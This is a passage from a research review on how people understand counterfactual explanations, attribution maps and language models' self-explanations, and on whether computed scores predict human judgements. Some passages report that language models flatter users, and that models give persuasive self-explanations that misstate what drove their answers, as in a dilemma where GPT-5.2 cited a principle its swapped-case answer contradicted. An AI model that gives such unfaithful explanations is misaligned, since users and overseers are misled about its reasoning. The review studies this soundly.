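Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals were psychologically more plausible because they differed least from what the player had done. They add that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that a large difference between two meals may be harder to take in. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

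### What the players may have learned

The experiment measures the disadvantage of distance better than the benefit of plausibility. The full dataset contained every possible meal, and Kuhl and colleagues trained the tree on a sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A meal outside the sample was therefore no less realistic than one inside it, so requiring the counterfactual to be a training example moved it further from the player's own meal without making it more realistic. In lending data, by contrast, the same requirement would rule out combinations that no applicant could have, such as being 20 years old with 15 years in the same job.

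The players also had no expectations for a counterfactual to match. Kuhl and colleagues point out that a novice at the start of the game has no reason to think one meal more likely than another. The researchers chose an abstract setting to keep differences in prior knowledge from affecting the results. The result therefore doesn't show how a loan officer, who knows what applicants are usually like, would respond to a counterfactual that describes an atypical applicant.

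The scoring may have exaggerated the difference. The game multiplied the pack each round, so a player who found an ideal meal with five rounds left could turn 10 aliens into 320. A few such players could have produced much of the final gap. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) describes a version by the same researchers that adds or removes up to ten aliens per round instead. They made this change because a few very large packs could distort the results.

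That paper compares showing people the closest counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, in two experiments with 39 and 43 people in the final analysis. The counterfactuals clearly helped in both. In the first experiment, which had the more complicated rule, everyone without counterfactuals had the minimum pack of two by the last round.

Larger packs do not necessarily mean that players understood the rule, though, because players could also grow their packs by copying the suggested meals. A follow-up experiment in *For Better or Worse* (2023) suggests that copying is a serious possibility. It analysed the games of 158 people to compare counterfactuals showing a better meal, counterfactuals showing a worse meal, a mixture of the two, and no explanation.

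Players who saw better meals began to outperform those without explanations in round 4, after only one feedback screen. One screen gives very little information for learning a rule about two plants, but it is enough to copy a meal. Players who saw only worse meals, which were not worth copying, did no better than those without explanations. In the survey, players who had seen better meals classified 6.6 out of 10 plants correctly on average, compared with 6.7 for players without explanations.

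*For Better or Worse* instead suggests that people learn more from feedback that fits their goal of improving. Players might also have learned something they couldn't put into words. A few rounds without feedback, in which players had to build on unfamiliar meals, would help show whether they had learned the rule. The original comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals needs the same check, because players shown the closest counterfactuals had larger packs but were no better at naming the plants that mattered.

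### The counterfactuals people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues instead had people produce counterfactuals. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then showed 42 computer science students 50 digits it got wrong, along with the network's answer and the right one. The students edited each digit with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five other students did the same for 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

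Four computer methods edited the same images. One was Wachter and colleagues' standard search. The other three, including REVISE, added some form of plausibility.

People changed the digits more than three of the methods did. The exception was REVISE, whose changes were about as large as people's or larger, depending on the distance measure. The students told to make minimal changes did make smaller ones, but these were still larger than the changes from those three methods.

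People's edits also produced clearer examples of the right category. Delaney and colleagues measured the network's average confidence in that category while randomly switching off parts of the network. For digits, it was 0.94 for people's edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the methods. For doodles, it was 0.71 for people's edits and between 0.16 and 0.34 for the methods. The network also treated people's edits as more similar to typical examples of the category. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, whereas the methods that found an answer made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

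Delaney and colleagues conclude that people do not make minimal edits, and that methods should produce counterfactuals closer to typical examples. This seems to conflict with the Alien Zoo result, but the tasks differ in what people already knew. People can recognise and use a typical 5 because they know what a 5 looks like, but they have no such knowledge of alien meals. The smallest changes to an image may also be invisible, while a player can easily see that a meal has one more leaf.

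The task may have encouraged large edits. The students had to help a program that had just made a mistake, and they didn't know how much change would be enough, so it was sensible to make the 5 unmistakable. Their edits don't show that they would have learned more about the network from an unmistakable 5. Such an image would tell them little about which feature of the original caused the mistake. Delaney and colleagues also averaged the students' edits of each image before comparing them with the methods' edits, and averaging may have made the students' edits look more typical than any one person's drawing.

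### Learning to predict an app's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested understanding more directly. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: how much the person drank, how long they drank, their body weight, their gender, and whether they had a full stomach.

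In a training phase, participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's verdict after each one. One group also received counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group received causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A third group saw only a description of the verdict. Participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback. The accuracy figures below cover both phases, and the satisfaction and trust scores are sums of ratings.

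| Explanation | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group given descriptions (p = .003), but not significantly better than the causal group (p = .245). Guessing between the two possible verdicts would give 50% accuracy, so even the best group had learned only a modest amount. Counterfactual explanations had a much clearer advantage over causal ones in satisfaction and trust.

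Warren and colleagues also found that people did better on categorical features (gender and stomach fullness) than on continuous ones (weight, duration and units of alcohol). Whichever explanation people had seen, their accuracy on categorical features rose from training to test, while their accuracy on continuous ones stayed about the same. They suggest that a feature may be easier to learn when it has fewer values. The cases included 60 different durations and 36 different weights, but gender and stomach fullness had two values each. They point out that methods for generating counterfactuals do not favour categorical features.

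The choice of cases could explain much of this difference. Warren and colleagues kept a case only if changing the feature in question would reverse the app's verdict. The formula gives a woman a higher blood alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in the gender cases had to be over the limit and every man under it. The test questions also named the feature to consider, so anyone who noticed this pattern could answer every gender question correctly while ignoring the other four features. A similar pattern would work for full and empty stomachs, but not for weight, because a person of 80 kilograms could be on either side of the limit. People may therefore have learned a pattern in the test cases rather than found categorical features easier to understand.

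Byrne, a co-author of that study, reviews the wider evidence and reaches a similar conclusion. People rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the two improve predictions about equally. Counterfactuals may be better at changing people's minds. In experiments where people chose between two public health programmes, about a fifth to a quarter switched when an AI system recommended the one they had not chosen. When the system added that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse under their original choice, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation did not have this effect.

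Predicting an output is also one of the easier tests of understanding. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood a system that recommends things to groups. Participants took about 38 seconds to spot an error, 53 seconds to predict a recommendation, and 113 seconds to answer a question about how the recommendation would change under different circumstances. They may have needed to predict several outputs in a row to answer that last kind of question. The times were similar with and without explanations.

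### Loan decisions and house prices

People don't always find counterfactuals easy to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided whether to accept loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and others saw the prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. The feature-based explanation was a bar chart of SHAP scores. The counterfactual explanation was a table of three altered applications with the changed values highlighted.

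At the end, participants rated how easy the explanation was to understand. Those shown counterfactuals gave significantly lower ratings than those shown the bar chart (p = .0152). This was a single question in an exploratory analysis, but the difference from the drink-driving study makes sense because one sentence about units of alcohol is easier to follow than three applications that may each differ from the original in several ways.

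The lower ratings did not go with worse decisions. Counterfactuals (p = .0149) and feature-based explanations (p = .0349) were both associated with higher accuracy, but neither result met the study's threshold of .01. In a further analysis, the estimated benefit of counterfactuals on a log-odds scale was 0.87 when the AI system was wrong and 0.03 when it was right. If this holds up, the counterfactuals mainly helped people notice bad predictions. However, each participant saw only three wrong predictions in the main part of the study, and Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis as a test of their hypotheses.

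Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, distinguished making good decisions from understanding the model. In their study, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help and received either no explanation, SHAP scores, the closest counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The closest counterfactual described one altered version of the house that the model would price €50,000 lower. The interval counterfactual gave a range for each feature, describing a set of such houses.

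For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation before estimating the true price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations (a coefficient of −0.164 on a standardised scale, p < .05). The coefficient for the closest counterfactuals was similar, at −0.123 (p = .079). Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, although they describe interval explanations as clearly superior.

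For the next 20 houses, participants saw only the features and had to predict the model's output. Of their tasks, this one comes closest to measuring understandability. No explanation made a significant difference, even though participants had seen explanations for all the earlier houses and saw another after each prediction.

Finally, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. With all the features visible, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. The model generally made smaller errors than people did alone, so anyone who stayed closer to its predictions would have done better. The interval group may therefore have estimated the first 20 prices more accurately because they trusted the model more, without understanding it any better.

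## Whether computed scores predict people's ratings

Because user studies are expensive, researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by computed scores for properties such as closeness and plausibility. These scores can replace user studies only if they match people's judgements of the explanations or, better, what people learn from them.

### Seven scores and five ratings

In March 2026, researchers published a direct comparison of computed scores and people's ratings for counterfactuals. They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, which covered mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The five ratings included understandability, plausibility, satisfaction and whether the explanation gave enough detail. The researchers also used a measure of overall quality and computed seven scores for each counterfactual.

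Two of the scores represent closeness. Sparsity concerns how many features change, and proximity concerns how far they move. The trust score comes nearest to measuring counterfactual plausibility. Other researchers devised it in 2018 to judge whether a classifier's prediction is reliable, and it compares two distances:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

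For a successful counterfactual, the predicted class is the target class. If the changed input lies 2 units from real examples of that class and 6 units from the nearest examples of any other, the score is 6/2 = 3. A high score means the changed input looks like a real member of the target class.

A fourth score, completeness, is the share of the five largest SHAP scores that belongs to features the counterfactual changed. If the five scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the counterfactual changes the first and third features, its completeness is 0.55. Changing one more feature never lowers completeness, but it makes the counterfactual less sparse. A counterfactual can be the best on both completeness and sparsity only if a single feature has all the importance.

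Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.307, p = .004). It accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality (r² = 0.094). The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

Those six may be close to zero partly because the datasets differed. For mushrooms, several scores, including sparsity, proximity and diversity, correlated negatively with satisfaction, detail and overall quality (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Opposite correlations, like those for diversity, can cancel out when the datasets are combined.

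The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This assumes that higher ratings are better. If 1 were the best rating, both preferences would be reversed, although the correlations would be just as strong. One result would make more sense that way, because it is odd that people found more sufficient detail in counterfactuals that changed less. The direction of these preferences is therefore less certain than the finding that no score predicted ratings across all three datasets.

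Each dataset also had few counterfactuals, about 28 on average. With that number, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.37 to be significant, and the study was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The heart disease result therefore doesn't rule out moderate relationships. On the other hand, seven scores, six outcomes and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of them would be significant at the .05 level by chance.

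All the counterfactuals came from one generation method. If that method always searches for close counterfactuals, closeness may vary too little to correlate with people's ratings. In addition, developers use scores mainly to choose between methods, and a study of one method cannot test whether the scores are useful for that.

### Combining the scores

Scores that predict little separately might do better together. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven, with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on counterfactuals that it had not been fitted to. They measured success by

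R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative R² means that guessing the average rating would have been more accurate. Linear regression had an average R² of −1.253, and random forests did best with an average of −0.474.

The most favourable results the researchers describe in detail are for satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals. Random forests did better than always guessing the average rating for 95 of the 127 combinations of scores, with a mean R² of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.331. The maximum overstates how well the scores predict satisfaction, because it is the best of 127 attempts. The best combinations used three or four scores, and adding more made predictions worse.

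The researchers attribute the failure to structural limits in what the scores capture, but the small samples explain it equally well. With 28 counterfactuals and five-fold cross-validation, each model learned from about 22 examples, which is very few for fitting up to seven scores. A model trained on so little data can do worse than always guessing the average rating, even if the scores contain useful information. Still, the result shows that nobody should expect a formula fitted to a few dozen counterfactuals to replace people's ratings.

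### What satisfied people in CounterEval

Another approach is to find out which qualities matter to people before trying to compute them. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, created the CounterEval dataset for this purpose. They wrote 30 scenarios, mostly based on the output of counterfactual algorithms, and had 206 people rate each one for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. In one scenario, a 31-year-old divorced woman who works 20 hours a week learns that she would earn an above-average salary if she had a bachelor's degree.

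The scenarios were deliberately varied. Some included recommendations to change one's age or lower one's level of education. The recommended raise was €10,000 in some and €1,000 in others. Some changed two connected features, such as hours studied and average grade, in conflicting directions.

A follow-up, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), excluded ten unreliable participants and used ratings of the seven qualities to predict satisfaction. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction rises when one rating rises by a point and the others stay the same. It also shows a factor analysis, which identifies groups of ratings that rise and fall together. A loading near 1 means a rating follows a factor closely.

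| Rating | What people judged | Effect on satisfaction | Loading on first factor | Loading on second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the outcome | 0.362 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are practical and realistic | 0.358 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | 0.170 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Complexity | Level of detail, from too simple to too complex | 0.080 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
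| Consistency | Whether the parts fit together | 0.067 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Fairness | Whether it avoids bias and sensitive features | 0.017 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Understandability | Whether the phrasing was clear | −0.069 | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still explained 58%.

These figures are far higher than those in the 2026 comparison, but Domnich and colleagues had the much easier task of predicting one rating from the same person's other ratings. They also found that some participants gave generally high ratings and others generally low ones, which makes all the ratings correlate regardless of the explanation. The wording of the questions adds to the overlap. The satisfaction question asked whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and people who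 doubted that the changes were possible, or that they would work, could hardly agree.

Feasibility also differs from computed plausibility, because it depends on whether someone could get from the original input to the changed one. For example, changing a 45-year-old applicant's age to 30 may produce an ordinary profile, but the applicant cannot become younger. A method could therefore score well for plausibility and still recommend changes that people dislike.

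"Trust" ratings measure whether people believe that the counterfactual would succeed. Despite the name, they have little to do with the computed trust score. People may be wrong about the model, for instance if they expect a degree to raise the predicted salary but the model ignores education.

### Why understandability stood apart in one study

In CounterEval, understandability loaded mainly on a factor of its own. In the 2026 comparison, all five ratings, including understandability, varied together, and a single component accounted for 74.1% of their variation. Understandability therefore seems to be separate from the other qualities in the first study but part of them in the second.

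The wording of the question accounts for most of the conflict. CounterEval participants rated the statement "I feel like I understood the phrasing of the explanation well", which Domnich and colleagues included mainly to filter out people with poor English. A participant could therefore give a high rating to an explanation that tells someone to become younger, because the phrasing is clear, and still consider it a terrible explanation.

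Understandability ratings also varied little between scenarios, because Domnich and colleagues wrote all 30 to be as clear as possible. The average understandability of a scenario was 4.82 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between scenarios, compared with 1.15 for feasibility. Any connection between unclear wording and dissatisfaction would therefore have been hard to detect. For the same reason, the negative effect of understandability on satisfaction in the table means little. That effect also appears only when the other ratings are held constant. By itself, understandability correlated positively with satisfaction.

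The percentages from the two analyses are not comparable either. CounterEval's first factor accounted for 40.5% of the variation after a rotation that spreads variation across factors to make them easier to interpret. Without rotation, the first component accounts for as much of the variation as a single component can.

The single component in the 2026 comparison is weak support for Zhou and colleagues' view that the properties are all forms of understandability. People who like an explanation may rate it highly on everything, so ratings can correlate even if the properties behind them don't. Zhou and colleagues' claim is about the properties themselves, and the computed scores for closeness and plausibility hardly followed the ratings.

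### Scores trained on ratings

Researchers can train a model to predict ratings if existing formulas don't. Domnich and colleagues had language models classify the average CounterEval ratings as low, medium or high. Without special training, the best model was right 63% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. With training on part of the data, accuracy reached 85%.

In that test, the model had already seen the same scenarios with other ratings, which helps when the ratings correlate. On entirely new scenarios, the best accuracy was 81%. The model was always right about understandability, but those ratings barely varied. It was right only half the time about trust, one of the two best predictors of satisfaction. There were six new scenarios, so each of these figures is based on six average ratings.

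Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did something similar for image classifiers on a larger scale in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Their PASTA dataset contains 633,000 ratings by 24 trained annotators of explanations from 20 methods. Annotators answered separate questions about whether an explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would have explained the predicted class. The researchers separated these because a map that highlights a dog to explain the prediction "cat" can be clear and still make no sense.

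Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a score to predict the annotators' answers. Because the score predicts how people will react to an explanation, a developer who used it alone would select for convincing explanations, with the dangers that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using it alongside a measure of correctness. Their results also suggest that ratings are a poor way to detect instability. When they altered an image, people noticed less change in heatmaps than in lists of concepts, probably because the image under the heatmap looked much the same.

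### Whether scores predict what people learn from attribution maps

Even if computed scores predicted people's ratings perfectly, they would not show whether people understand the model. In the Alien Zoo experiment, for example, players rated the two kinds of feedback almost the same, although one group ended up with larger packs. Research on attribution maps has also compared computed scores with people's ability to predict a model's behavior.

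For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied five images with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and did all this twice more with other images. A group's utility score is its accuracy divided by that of a group that never saw maps, so a score of 1 means no benefit.

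The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second identified two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so people who just named the animal would have predicted its answers badly.

| Attribution method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
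|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Attribution maps helped with the first two classifiers, but no method helped with the foxes. The ranking of the methods also changed. The plain input gradient tied for last place for huskies but tied for first for leaves.

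Colin and colleagues measured correctness with the deletion test and found that it did not predict utility. If anything, the relationship was negative, since the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the most correct by this measure. They also measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but there was no clear pattern for the leaves.

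The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps show where a classifier looks but not what it sees there. If a map highlights snow behind a wolf, people need no further explanation, but if it highlights the ears on two kinds of fox, they can't tell whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, shape or colour. People may therefore be unable to generalise from a map even if it is correct, simple and well aligned. This explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it comes largely from comparing three classifiers that differ in many other ways.

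Human-alignment scores have been no better at predicting how well people use attribution maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 laypeople decide whether a classifier's labels were right. They compared people's accuracy on each image with three measures of the map's overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

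One of their comparisons shows why a task like this is a weak test of correctness. Some participants saw maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time on a varied set of photographs, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. People who saw three similar training images did better than those who saw any of the maps, at 76.1%. On dog breeds, though, those examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

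*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) also compares computed scores with psychophysical experiments and concludes that the scores don't represent what matters to people.

### When experimenters control correctness

Real attribution methods differ in sharpness and detail as well as correctness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of correctness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment with 200 people that avoids this problem. The researchers drew irregular curves and added a peak or a valley to each one, which determined how a simulated AI classified it. Other bumps in the curve looked much the same, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The researchers varied the heatmap's horizontal position so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region, without changing its appearance.

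After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, with the heatmap still visible. They were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. So correctness can make a large difference when nothing else varies. The weak relationship in Colin and colleagues' study may be due to the other differences between methods, or to faults in the deletion test.

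The comparison of people's accuracy at 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, and the researchers ruled out a drop of ten percentage points or more between 70% and 55%. They describe this pattern as a threshold, but accuracy at 70% correctness was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

Participants also rated the explanations, and these ratings correlated with the participants' accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, most of the differences in accuracy were probably luck, which no rating could have predicted. If everyone had guessed on all 20 questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that ratings can't warn developers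 about faulty explanations, the purpose for which developers most need them.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that people misjudge their own understanding. The researchers studied features, the patterns a network responds to internally, in six vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with the active regions highlighted. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, while others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people.

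People were most confident about DINOv2, a model trained without labels, with a rating of 3.68 out of 5. But it scored lowest on the clicking task, which tested how well people could locate a model's features. It scored 71, where chance is 50 and the best model scored 86. People's descriptions also agreed least for DINOv2.

Features that responded to small, concentrated regions were easier to locate, and across the six models, a computed score for this concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. Models that grouped objects into broad categories as people do also had more understandable features. The overlap between the regions a model used and those people look at had a correlation of only 0.14 with the clicking score. With only six models and several candidate scores, some strong correlations could arise by chance. Colin and colleagues also did not test whether training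 a model to have more concentrated features would make it easier for people to understand.

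## Whether convincing explanations by language models predict their behaviour

An attribution method computes its scores from the model, by taking gradients or changing the input. When a language model explains its own answer, it writes more text, and nothing forces that text to describe what determined the answer. Developers train these models to write coherent, helpful replies, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models tend to agree with their users and flatter them. Training therefore rewards something close to human alignment in written explanations, whereas in attribution maps alignment is usually a by-product of the method. As a result, people may find a written explanation convincing whether or not it is correct.

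A model can even give reasons for an answer it did not choose. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had language models do this for questions they had answered correctly, to check whether a new way of scoring explanations would distinguish these explanations from those for the answers the models chose.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

The new score measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's answers to related questions after reading its explanation of one answer. This comes close to measuring understandability.

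In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes and explains that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answers no. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 will answer a related question.

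Two numbers describe an explanation:

precision = (follow-up questions predicted correctly) / (follow-up questions the explanation settles)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between the questions it settles)

Suppose there are four follow-up questions, about pork belly, pepperoni, ham and the city's airport. From the explanation, a reader can predict GPT-4's answers to the first three but not to the airport question, so that one is excluded. If GPT-4 answers two of the three as the reader predicted, precision is 2/3.

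An explanation is more general when the questions it settles differ more from each other. One measure of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring very common words. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that also settled questions about other cities would be more general.

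Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and explain their answers. Language models then wrote follow-up questions, and people predicted the answers from the explanations, using common sense to fill gaps. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should predict that it will answer yes when asked whether pigs can. A wrong prediction may therefore mean only that the model lacks the fact that pigs are omnivores.

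Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explaining before or after answering made no clear difference. When the researchers forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score detects explanations that contradict what a model would otherwise answer.

People's impressions were a much poorer guide. Annotators rated four explanations per question for factual accuracy and logical coherence, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.012 with precision. Different annotators' ratings correlated at 0.388, so they were not pure noise. Precision was noisier because it was based on only about six follow-up questions per explanation. That noise would weaken any correlation, but a strong one would probably still have been visible.

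Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that agreement with people is no evidence of correctness, and in Chen and colleagues' results it didn't indicate understandability either. This doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues' narrower claim, which concerns explanations that are equally correct.

### Explanations of summaries and medical advice

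Nobody can predict a summary word for word, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into small pieces and measures precision, the share of those pieces that also hold for the model's output in a new case. If the explanation is that a summary includes the key event, the date and a quotation, but the model's summary of another article contains only the event and the date, precision is 2/3.

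Human annotators applied this to GPT-4 Turbo. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model explained itself before writing and 0.89 when it did so afterwards. For medical advice, precision was 0.51 and 0.59 respectively. Generality was also lower for medical advice, at 0.20 to 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for news.

The method may explain part of the medical result. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and annotators judged that it did so correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. However, when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to follow, precision rose to 1.00, which suggests that the model normally departs from its explanations.

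The high precision for news is weak evidence that explanations help readers predict a model's behaviour, because almost any competent summary mentions the key event and a reader could predict that without an explanation. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare predictions made with and without it, as several studies from 2026 do.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

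Language models also struggle to explain themselves through counterfactuals. In the 2025 experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the models' average success on income data fell from 97.14% without restrictions to 36.30% when they had to make the smallest change that would work.

The unrestricted counterfactuals may be poor explanations despite their high success rate. Suppose a model values a house above $1.5 million only if it has at least 4,000 square feet, and the original house has 3,000. A counterfactual with 10,000 square feet succeeds, but it shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000. If it also adds bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, the reader can't tell which change mattered. A counterfactual that changed only the size, to 4,000 square feet, would reveal far more. One with 3,500 would be close to the original house but false, and an owner who relied on it would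 build an extension that was too small.

Mayne and colleagues could measure this problem exactly because they had each model classify every possible input, including all 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income data, and so knew the closest successful counterfactual. Without restrictions, OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on average it overshot the closest counterfactual by 16% of the data's full range for incomes, 42% for houses and 50% for heart disease. When o3 was asked for minimal changes, its successful counterfactuals overshot by only 1% or 2%, but only about 40% of its counterfactuals for the income data succeeded. Across all models and datasets, the share that exactly matched the closest counterfactual was 2.9% without restrictions and 14.9% when the models were asked for minimal changes.

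Inconsistent predictions don't explain the failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed income counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain them either, since o3 identified the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials.

A more likely cause is that the models don't consider how they themselves would respond. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and often wrote as if it were explaining another model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

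Language models edit texts more successfully when they can test their edits. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), language models rewrote texts to change a separate classifier's output. If an edit failed, the model received feedback and tried again. The success rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of three earlier methods, but similarity to the original text was 4.95% lower. Developers could let a model test counterfactuals about itself in the same way, but the result would then depend on experiments, not on the model's knowledge of itself.

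### Confident readers and wrong predictions

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Such an explanation can still accurately describe the faulty reasoning behind the answer, but it makes the error harder to notice.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that is wrong about the model. The researchers presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation was readable, but anyone who believed it would have expected GPT-5.2 to continue in both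 cases.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how explanations affect people's predictions. They told 28 participants how a "robot", actually GPT-4, had answered a yes-or-no question, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without an explanation and then with one.

Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each round, that is 14 more correct answers, which could be chance. The explanation always came second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question again.

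Participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Other explanations led participants to abandon a correct first guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from it that the robot would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

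Explanations helped language models make the same kind of prediction far more than they helped people, raising a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 31. These averages cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about studies that use language models in place of human readers, as most recent ones do.

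### Whether newer models explain themselves better

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers the best evidence that newer models' explanations are informative. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models when it appeared. Each model made yes-or-no judgements about records such as patients or employees and explained them. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a similar record that differed in at most two features. The main score is

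normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of error that an explanation removes. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes across subjects. Larger models did better within one family of open models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones.

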